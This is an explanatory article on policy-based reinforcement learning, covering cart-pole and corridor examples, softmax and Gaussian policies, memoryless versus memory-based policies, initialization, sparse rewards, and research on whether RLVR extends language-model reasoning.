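# Policy-based reinforcement learning: policies that map observations to actions, trained by gradient descent or evolution

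## What a policy is and what it is trained to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, each action receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Uses described in OpenAI's introductory chapter *Part 1* include controlling robots, playing Go and the video game Dota, and playing Atari games from raw pixels. In policy-based reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the *policy*, the function that takes what the system observes and returns what it does.

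### A cart and a pole

A pole is hinged to a cart that rolls along a frictionless track, and the task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a simulation of this problem, which is small enough to describe completely.

The program that picks the pushes is the *agent*. Everything it acts on (cart, pole, track, gravity) is the *environment*. A real cart's motor would also be part of the environment, because the agent can only send it commands and cannot control how it responds.

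At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here a list of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A sample first observation in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* is roughly (0.012, −0.010, 0.023, 0.015), which describes a cart near the centre of the track and a pole almost upright and almost still. The agent then chooses an *action*, either 0 to push the cart left or 1 to push it right, always with the same force. The simulator calculates how the cart and pole move, then returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that in this task is +1 at every step.

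An *episode* is one complete attempt. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, which in this task equals the number of steps the attempt lasted. A step with the pole exactly vertical earns the same +1 as a step with the pole at 11 degrees and falling, so balancing increases the return only by keeping the episode from ending sooner.

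Many methods multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting can also shrink important differences. With the same $\gamma$, balancing for 250 steps gives a discounted sum of about 92, and balancing for the full 500 steps, twice as long, gives only about 99. From here on, "return" means the undiscounted sum.

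The *state* is the full condition of the environment, and the *observation* is the part of it that reaches the agent. In the cart-pole simulation the two are the same, since the simulator needs only those four numbers to compute the next step. A single photograph of the cart and pole would be only a partial observation, because it leaves out the two velocities. A leaning pole that is falling looks the same in it as one that is swinging back up. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows a door, when the maze has many such doors and each calls for a different move. As OpenAI points out, papers routinely write the policy as a function of the state $s$ even when the agent has only the observation $o$.

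### From observation to action

The policy $\pi(a \mid o; \theta)$ gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, where $\theta$ stands for the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the function. In most current work the function is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. OpenAI's example network has two hidden layers of 64 units. For the cart and pole task, which has four inputs and two outputs, it has 4,610 parameters. Training changes the parameters but not the connections between units.

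The two numbers that come out are not yet probabilities. They are *logits*, unrestricted scores, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $h_a$ is the logit of action $a$, then

$$\pi(a \mid o; \theta) = \frac{e^{h_a}}{\sum_b e^{h_b}}$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. Suppose the network returns 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right. The exponentials are about 1.65 and 4.48, so the agent pushes left with probability 0.27 and right with probability 0.73, and a random draw settles which. Adding 10 to both logits would change nothing, because only the gap between them counts. With two actions the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit of right minus the logit of left. A gap of 5 already gives right a probability above 0.99, but no finite gap gives exactly 1, so a softmax policy always keeps some chance of trying the other action. A language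 model under reinforcement learning has an output of the same form. Its observation is the text so far, its actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the softmax runs over many thousands of them.

This recipe needs a list of actions, and some tasks have none. In Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, a second simulation of the cart and pole, the action is a force anywhere between −3 and 3 newtons. The usual answer is a Gaussian policy. The network returns a mean $\mu_\theta(o)$, the centre of a bell curve, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the curve's width. The agent draws its action from that curve:

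$$a = \mu_\theta(o) + \sigma z$$

where $z$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a mean of 0.8 newtons and a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the pushes fall between 0.3 and 1.3 newtons. A bell curve has no ends, so now and then a draw lands outside the permitted range, and the program has to clip it.

The network can also output the spread, which then varies with the observation, or the spread can be a separate parameter that is the same for every observation. OpenAI's own implementations use a separate parameter. In both cases the program stores the logarithm of the standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm can take any value, so training doesn't need a rule to keep $\sigma$ positive. A robot with several joints gets one mean and one spread per joint. If the spread is zero, the policy is deterministic and the same observation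 always produces the same command.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), distinguishes policies that depend only on the current state from general policies that can use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. If the agent sees the full state, and the rules of the environment depend only on the present and do not change over time, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If the agent's observations leave out part of the state, this is no longer guaranteed, and a *reactive* policy, which depends only on the current observation, may do worse than one with memory.

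### The objective

A policy with random actions gives a different return each time, and the environment may add chance of its own. Training therefore aims at the average. Call the whole sequence of states, observations and actions in an episode a trajectory, $\tau$, and its return $R(\tau)$. The objective is the expected return

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

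which is the average return over all the trajectories that the policy with parameters $\theta$ could produce, each weighted by its probability. For an episode of $T$ steps that probability is a product:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

$\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the last factor is the environment's rule for which state comes next. For simplicity, the formula treats each observation as determined by the state. The cart-pole simulation starts with each of the four numbers chosen at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and the physics after that is deterministic.

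The parameters $\theta$ appear in only one of the three kinds of factor. Training can change what the agent does in each situation, and therefore which situations it reaches, but it cannot change the physics. We usually have no formula for the physics, so we cannot compute $J$ exactly, but we can estimate it by running the policy for a number of episodes and averaging the returns. Separate sections below cover the two ways of raising $J$ from such samples, following an estimated gradient and trying random perturbations of $\theta$.

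The training algorithm uses the reward to change $\theta$, while the policy is a function from observations to actions. OpenAI notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably and say things like "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally it goes beyond the set-up. In the cart-pole task, for example, the reward is not among the four numbers that the network receives. A later section discusses whether training can nonetheless produce a network with some internal description of its goal.

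### Two other ways to choose an action

Value-based methods learn to predict returns instead. They estimate an action-value function $Q(o, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ now and acting well from then on, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. For the cart and pole, the value network could have the same shape as the policy network above, but its two outputs would be predicted returns. If they were 180 for left and 184 for right, the agent would push right, and one could check the prediction by counting steps. A policy network's logits are not predictions and matter only through the probabilities they produce. Hugging Face's *What are the policy-based methods?* describes the policy in a value-based method as implicit, because a fixed rule generates it from the values. Often the rule is to take the best-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally,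 to keep exploring. Because the agent compares estimates to choose an action, a tiny change in them can switch its choice, whereas softmax probabilities would shift only slightly. A continuous force is also awkward to handle, because there are infinitely many actions to compare. The two families overlap, since many policy-based methods also learn a value function. They use it to improve the training signal, and the policy still chooses the actions.

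Model-based methods use a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and a proposed action. With a good model of the cart and pole, a program could simulate all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes, add up the predicted rewards for each, make the first push of the best sequence, and repeat the process at the next step. Comparing possible futures before acting in this way is called planning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) defines a model-free method as one that learns a controller without learning a model, and a model-based method as one that learns a model and derives the controller from it. The survey describes the question of which is better as a matter of some debate. A model is useful only if it is accurate, and for many problems an accurate model is harder to obtain than a decent policy. The two approaches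 are also often combined, for instance by training a policy on experience generated by a learned model. The policies in the following sections are model-free unless the text says otherwise.

### A corridor with one parameter

A network with 4,610 parameters is too big to follow by hand, so the next few sections use a much smaller problem, the short corridor from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook (Example 13.1). For this problem, we can write $J$ exactly.

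The corridor has three squares in a row and an exit beyond the third. The agent starts in the first square and chooses "left" or "right" at every step. In the first and third squares it moves in the chosen direction, except that "left" in the first square leaves it where it is. In the middle square the directions are reversed, and "right" takes the agent back to the first square while "left" takes it on to the third. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent gets out, so the return is minus the number of steps. The agent receives the same observation in all three squares, so a reactive policy must use the same probabilities in each. Such a policy is fully described by one number $p$, the probability of choosing "right".

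To find the expected return, let $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ be the expected returns from the three squares onwards. Each equals the cost of one step plus the average of what comes next:

$$V_1 = -1 + pV_2 + (1-p)V_1$$
$$V_2 = -1 + pV_1 + (1-p)V_3$$
$$V_3 = -1 + (1-p)V_2$$

The last equation is shorter because "right" in the third square leads out, and after that there is nothing more to pay. The first gives $V_1 = V_2 - 1/p$. Putting that and the third equation into the second leaves an equation in $V_2$ alone, with the solution $V_2 = -(3-p)/(p(1-p))$. Subtracting $1/p$ gives the expected return from the start:

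$$J(p) = V_1 = -\frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator goes to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ because an agent that always moves left never leaves the first square, and one that always moves right shuttles between the first two forever. The expected return is about −42 at $p = 0.1$ and about −24 at $p = 0.9$, so the good policies lie somewhere in the middle.

Training works on parameters that can take any value, and $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1. So let

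$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

which is the two-action softmax again, with $\theta$ as the gap between the logits. This is about as small as a policy can get: one parameter, a constant observation and two actions. Substituting it into $J(p)$ and simplifying gives

$$J(\theta) = -6 - 2e^{\theta} - 4e^{-\theta}$$

Raising $\theta$ makes "right" more likely. The term $2e^{\theta}$ is the penalty for choosing "right" too often, and $4e^{-\theta}$ is the heavier penalty for choosing "left" too often.

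At $\theta = 0$ the agent chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, and the expected return is −12. Returns from single episodes vary widely. The quickest way out is right, left, right, which gives a return of −3 and happens in one episode out of eight, but some episodes last thirty steps or more. A training algorithm without the formula has only these varying returns to learn from.

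## What a policy without memory can and cannot do

An agent that observes the full state of its environment needs no memory to act optimally, as long as the environment's rules depend only on the present state. Researchers call such an environment a *Markov decision process*. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from the classical result that every such process with finitely many states has an optimal policy that is reactive and deterministic.

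To see why, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy could get from state $s$ onwards, including policies with perfect memory. The future depends on the past only through $s$, so this number is the same however the agent got there. Taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible is worth

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and the sum weights each possible next state by its probability. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the agent's history, so the action with the highest $Q^*$ is the best one after every history that leads to $s$. Randomness doesn't help either. A random mix of actions is worth the weighted average of their $Q^*$ values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

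Suppose the squares of the corridor had visible numbers. From the third square, "right" leads out, so $V^*(3) = -1$. From the middle square, "left" leads to the third, for a total of −2, while "right" leads back to the start, so getting out takes at least 4 steps. From the first square, "right" gives −3. The optimal policy is a table with three entries (right, left, right), and memory could not improve on it.

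The theorem has two limits. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, and the state must then include that count. The theorem also shows only that a good function exists, and that function may be very complicated. In principle a perfect chess player could be reactive, because the position (with castling rights and the record of repetitions) determines the best move, but nobody can write out the table of best moves. "Reactive" describes a policy's inputs, and a reactive policy may compute a great deal before it returns an action.

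### Squares that look the same

In the actual corridor, all three squares look the same to the agent, a problem known as *perceptual aliasing*. So the table has only one entry, and neither "always right" nor "always left" ever reaches the exit.

A random policy does get out. The slope of $J(\theta) = -6 - 2e^{\theta} - 4e^{-\theta}$ is $-2e^{\theta} + 4e^{-\theta}$, which is zero when $e^{2\theta} = 2$. This gives

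$$p = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{1+\sqrt{2}} = 2-\sqrt{2} \approx 0.586, \qquad J = -6-4\sqrt{2} \approx -11.66$$

The best reactive policy chooses "right" more often than "left", because "right" is the correct move in two of the three squares. Most of the benefit comes from randomising at all, since choosing by a fair coin flip already scores −12. A value-based agent that takes its preferred action nine times in ten, and otherwise picks at random, chooses "right" with probability $p$ of either 0.95 or 0.05, which scores about −44 or −82 respectively.

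An agent with one bit of memory does far better. If it first chooses right and then always chooses the opposite of its last action, it goes right, left, right and leaves the corridor in three steps. Its return is −3, the same as for an agent that can see which square it is on. The gap widens quickly in longer corridors. With $n$ squares, any of which may have reversed directions, a coin-flipping agent needs $n(n+1)$ steps on average. For 30 squares that is 930 steps, while an agent that counts its steps and knows which squares are reversed needs 30.

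Singh and colleagues proved their results on memoryless policies with an even smaller environment. It has two states that look alike and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of $+R$ and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the actions swap roles. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted returns are as follows.

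| Policy | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the paying action | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Picks A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| Always picks A, starting where A pays | −8 |

A policy that always chooses A receives one reward and is then penalised forever, because the wrong action leaves the agent in the state where it is wrong. A policy that chooses at random eventually picks the other action and leaves that state. Randomising can help in this way only when states that look alike call for different actions. Singh and colleagues point to the same effect in game theory, where the opponent's unseen move acts as hidden state and the best strategy is often random.

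Raising $R$ widens every gap in the table without limit. This proves their theorems that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and still arbitrarily worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state. These are worst cases proved by example, so they don't show how much hidden state usually reduces performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) describes an important class of problems in which the best memoryless policy is close to optimal even though the agent observes little. Hasinoff expects poor results especially where the agent must gather information. For example, an agent without memory can't use what it read on a sign after it turns a corner.

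Under full observation, a single policy is best from every state at once, but under partial observation there may be no such policy. Singh and colleagues construct a case in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so no policy maximises both. Comparing policies then requires deciding how much each situation counts, and $J$ does this by averaging over the starting states.

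### Finding the best memoryless policy

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* (Murphy, 2000) gives the number of deterministic memoryless policies as $|A|^{|Y|}$ for $|A|$ actions and $|Y|$ observations. With two actions, there are about a million policies for 20 observations and about a trillion for 40.

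A fully observed problem has just as many deterministic policies, but the equation for $Q^*$ lets an algorithm choose each state's action by comparing a few numbers. When state is hidden, the choices interact, because changing the action for one observation changes how often the agent is in each of the states that produce another, which can change the best action for that one. Hasinoff reports that Littman also constructed simple examples in which Q-learning, a standard value-based method, oscillates instead of settling. However, Littman found the problem suited to branch-and-bound search, which discards a whole group of policies once it can show that none of them beats the best found so far.

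The search is still hard when policies can be random. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved that it is NP-hard even for "blind" controllers like the corridor policy, which ignore all observations and use the same action probabilities at every step. They also showed that the problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which nobody has shown to be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The $\sqrt{2}$ in the corridor's optimum illustrates this difficulty on a small scale, since the best probabilities may not be fractions that a program can write down exactly.

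Unlimited memory makes the exact problem harder still. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), finding the best policy over the whole history is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can solve it in every case. In practice, people settle for less than the exact optimum. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh used four problems to test a method that looks for a locally optimal random policy, one that no small change improves. Hasinoff also cites 1998 work by Loch and Singh, in which a value-based method that passes credit back over many steps found optimal solutions to some of the small problems in the literature.

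### Ways of adding memory

A policy with memory takes the current observation and the contents of its memory, and returns an action and new memory contents. *My Brain is Full* (2013) shows that this is a memoryless policy in a larger environment. If the environment has states $S$ and the memory has possible contents $M$, the combined system has states $S \times M$, and the policy acts on the part of the combined state that it observes. In the corridor, three squares and one bit make six combined states, and the policy sees only the bit, which is enough. The same paper reports that policies with a limited memory often beat the best memoryless policy by a wide margin.

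Ideally the memory would hold the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. Murphy explains that the belief state summarises the whole history without losing anything relevant, so the problem becomes a Markov decision process again, with beliefs in place of states. By the theorem from the start of this section, some policy that depends only on the current belief is then optimal. But computing beliefs requires a model of the environment, and when Murphy wrote, exact solution methods could handle only a few dozen states. Model-free training uses substitutes that take less computation.

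With *stacked frames*, the program gives the policy the last $k$ observations together. The policy can work out the velocities from two photographs of the cart and pole, but not from one. If the pole leans 2.0 degrees in one photograph and 2.2 degrees in the next, taken 0.02 seconds later, it is falling at 10 degrees per second. The network only needs a wider input. But the policy can't use anything older than $k$ steps, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with $k$. In the corridor, the observations all look the same, so the stack would have to include past actions to be of much use.

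*Recurrent state.* A recurrent network computes a list of numbers $h_t$ from the previous list and the new observation, and chooses its action from the result:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid h_t; \theta)$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of fixed length, but there is no fixed limit on how long it can hold information. A number in it that changes when the agent reads a sign can stay changed for a thousand steps, until the agent reaches the junction. The network can therefore use $h_t$ to choose an action that depends on something in the past. Murphy presents recurrent networks as a solution to the problem that a fixed window drops older observations. The drawback is that the network must learn what to store as well as what to do, and the reward for storing the right thing may come much later.

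*A transformer's context.* A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives a long sequence of earlier inputs at once. For each new output, it computes weights that determine how much each earlier item contributes, a mechanism called attention. This works like a very long stack of frames with a learned way of selecting from it. The inputs don't have to be compressed into a short list as they arrive, so a detail that seemed unimportant at first is still available if it matters later. However, computation grows with the length of the sequence, and items that no longer fit in the context are lost.

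### A language model that reads its own output

A language model's parameters don't change while it is answering, so given the same text, the network computes the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences. If we count the whole text so far as the observation, the model is a reactive policy.

The model's own actions change the text it receives as input. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24. The model writes that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68. When it comes to the sum, both numbers are in its input, and the network only has to add them. The mapping is the same as before, but the input is more helpful. If the model picks one of two approaches by chance, the text can also preserve that choice, so every later token can depend on it.

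Littman used the same arrangement on a tiny scale when he added a single bit of memory to the environment, outside the policy, with extra actions that let the policy set and reset it. Programs that run language models do keep intermediate results from earlier tokens, but only to save time, since they could recompute all of them from the text. Whether a language model has memory therefore depends on what counts as the observation. The model has a large memory if the observation is only the latest token, but if the observation is the whole context, it has no memory and needs none until the text outgrows the context.

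### Vehicles and robots without a central model

The idea that simple reactions can produce useful behaviour predates most of this work. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors in front and a motor for each of the two rear wheels. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, so that more light means more speed, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. An onlooker might call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, yet each is a reactive policy with two inputs and two outputs. Braitenberg argued that people who infer a mechanism from behaviour tend to imagine one more complicated than the real one.

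Rodney Brooks built real robots on similar lines at MIT from the mid-1980s. Most robots then built a central model from their sensor readings, planned in the model and then acted. Brooks thought this slow and fragile, because the model was always incomplete and soon out of date. He instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and further layers added other behaviours. Each layer was connected to sensors and could override the layers below it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued that a robot can use the world as its own model by looking again whenever it needs to know something. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices in this way. Its hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers, without any message from the part of the program that had found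 the can.

The main objection, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh made in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), is that looking again helps only with what the agent can sense. Kirsh accepted that much activity needs only the right perceptual cues, but argued that other tasks, such as taking precautions against a future danger or predicting what another agent will do, depend on things the agent cannot sense. The corridor supports him on one point, since the agent cannot work out which square it is in by looking, however often it looks. It gives less support to the conclusion that the agent needs a central model, because a single bit that flips after every move is enough to solve the corridor perfectly, and that bit represents neither the squares nor the exit. Brooks's own robots had small memories of this kind, in the form of timers and simple internal states.

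## The random starting point

The parameters $\theta$ need starting values before training, and without better information a program draws them at random. Giving every weight the same value would not work, because all the units in a layer would compute the same number, receive the same updates and stay identical.

*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Stable Baselines3, a popular software library, initializes networks by default for the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. For each hidden layer, the program draws a random orthogonal matrix, in which the lists of weights are perpendicular and equally long, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$. For the policy's output layer, the multiplier is only 0.01. The biases, which are constants added by each unit, start at zero.

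The small output layer makes the first policy nearly uniform. Take the cart-pole network, and let $x$ be the list of 64 numbers that leaves the last hidden layer. The gap between the two logits is

$$d = (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot x$$

where $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{left}}$ are the two lists of output weights. Each has length 0.01 and they are at right angles, so their difference has length $0.01\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.014. If the hidden units use tanh, a common nonlinear function with values between −1 and 1, the length of $x$ is at most $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The gap is then at most 0.113, and the probability of "right" lies between 0.47 and 0.53 whatever the agent observes. Without the factor of 0.01 the gap could reach 11.3, and the agent could start out almost certain to push one way in some situations, for no reason at all.

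An agent with a nearly uniform policy pushes the cart left or right with almost equal probability, and the pole usually falls after about 20 steps. The equivalent start in the corridor is $\theta = 0$, where the agent chooses each direction half the time and takes 12 steps on average to get out. If it started at $\theta = -5$, it would choose "right" less than 1% of the time and need about 600 steps on average.

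### How much the start changes the result

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. They varied more than 50 design choices and found that the initial policy, which papers rarely mention, had a surprisingly large effect. Smaller weights in the last policy layer raised performance on the humanoid by 66%, and the researchers recommend making these weights 100 times smaller. These tasks use a Gaussian policy with actions between −1 and 1, so small final weights put the mean action close to zero for every observation. A starting standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on four of the five bodies. Apart from the scale of the last layer, how the weights were drawn made little difference, although two common methods did worse than the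 rest.

The score in this study averages returns over the whole of training, so some of the 66% may reflect faster learning rather than a better final policy. Because all five tasks had continuous actions, the study did not test whether nearly uniform probabilities help an agent that chooses from a list of actions.

Two training runs with the same algorithm and settings can end differently. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, which affects the initial weights, the actions drawn during training and often the environment's starting states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups' average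 learning curves ($p = 0.0016$), even though both groups came from the same procedure. A researcher who compares two algorithms with five runs each could mistake a chance difference this large for progress. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

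*GzDRL* (2026) reports a newer measurement on a single simulated hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced policies with identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds had an average final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the average. Neither experiment shows how much of the spread comes from the initial weights, because a new seed changes every source of randomness at once. Running several seeds is still standard advice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating a single lucky seed as evidence.

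### Waiting for the first reward

In the cart-pole task every step earns a reward, so even random episodes have different returns, and training can favour the actions that led to the longer ones. Many other tasks pay nothing until the agent succeeds. Suppose there are four actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it makes ten particular moves in a row. A uniform policy does this with probability

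$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Until it happens, every episode has a return of 0, and the returns give no reason to prefer one change to $\theta$ over another.

A fast simulator running 1,000 steps per second can get through a million tries in about three hours. But with 20 required moves, the agent needs about a trillion tries, which would take 700 years at the same speed.

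The starting probabilities matter so much because the calculation raises them to the tenth power. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.5 succeeds once in 1,024 tries; at probability 0.1, it succeeds once in ten billion. If nobody knows which moves are correct, a uniform start is the safest choice, since any other start makes some sequences of moves rarer.

Because of the tenth power, a small update after the first success can make the next one much more likely. If the update raises the probability of each correct move from 0.25 to 0.3, the next success takes about 170,000 tries on average instead of a million. Early rewards therefore strongly influence the final policy, sometimes for the worse. Suppose three other moves in a row earn a reward of 0.1. A random agent finds these about once in 64 tries, so it will collect the small reward thousands of times before it first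 finds the large one. By then, training may have made the three moves almost certain. If the first of the ten moves now has a probability of 0.01, the large reward takes 25 times as many tries to find as it did at the start, even if the probabilities of the other nine moves haven't changed.

One remedy, *reward shaping*, adds smaller rewards along the way. If every correct move earned 0.1, a random agent would receive its first reward after about four tries and could learn the moves one at a time. But the agent then trains on a different reward, which can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the extra reward for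 moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a score. With this form, an agent that approaches the target and turns back loses what it gained.

An *entropy bonus* addresses early commitment instead, by adding a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. The entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\ln \pi(a \mid o)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. With four actions, it is 1.39 for a uniform policy and 0.17 for a policy that gives one action 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The bonus keeps the agent trying other actions after it has found a reward. It doesn't help the agent find the first reward sooner, because a uniform policy already has the highest possible entropy and still needs a million tries.

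Graded tasks, or a *curriculum*, shorten the search. The designer starts the agent one move from the goal, where it succeeds once in four tries, and sets the start one move further back each time the agent masters the remaining moves, so it has to discover only one new move at each stage. This works only if the designer can start episodes partway through the task. In games such as Go, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

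Training on demonstrations replaces the random start. The network first learns to predict an expert's moves from recordings. If it then makes each of the ten correct moves with probability 0.8, it succeeds about once in nine tries, and reinforcement learning can improve it from there.

### Does training add abilities to a pretrained model?

Language models get a start of this kind from *pretraining*, which teaches the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text before any reinforcement learning. With random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ tries. A pretrained model gets many questions right within a few tries, so reinforcement learning has successes to reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs code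 against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

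$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256, so a large $k$ reveals solutions that the model can produce but rarely does. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems. For maths they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a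 model find its existing solutions more efficiently without adding new ones.

With hundreds of attempts, a model could also reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest GSM8K school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model is weaker, because it comes from only two problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem.

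Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions whether the curves really cross. Values of pass@k for neighbouring $k$ come from the same sampled answers, so they share errors, and separate error bars cannot establish a crossing. Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four curves visibly crossed, but for three models the crossing failed a statistical test, and the fourth passed only narrowly. The losses may still be real, because the tests have little power to detect small ones. The limit on answer length also matters. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its answers, and its trained version in only 12%.

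Yang then removed most of these problems and still found real crossings. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 points at $k = 1$ and lost about 2 points at $k = 128$. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four versions of a small model with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. All four fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and were still behind at $k = 4{,}096$.

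The losses come from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In one example, a base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an idealised explanation, in which the model becomes fixed on a wrong answer before it has sampled a rare correct one.

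Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even when the crossing is real. RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, $p$ is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The decline therefore seems to depend on how people usually run RLVR, which makes it weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot extend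 a model's abilities.

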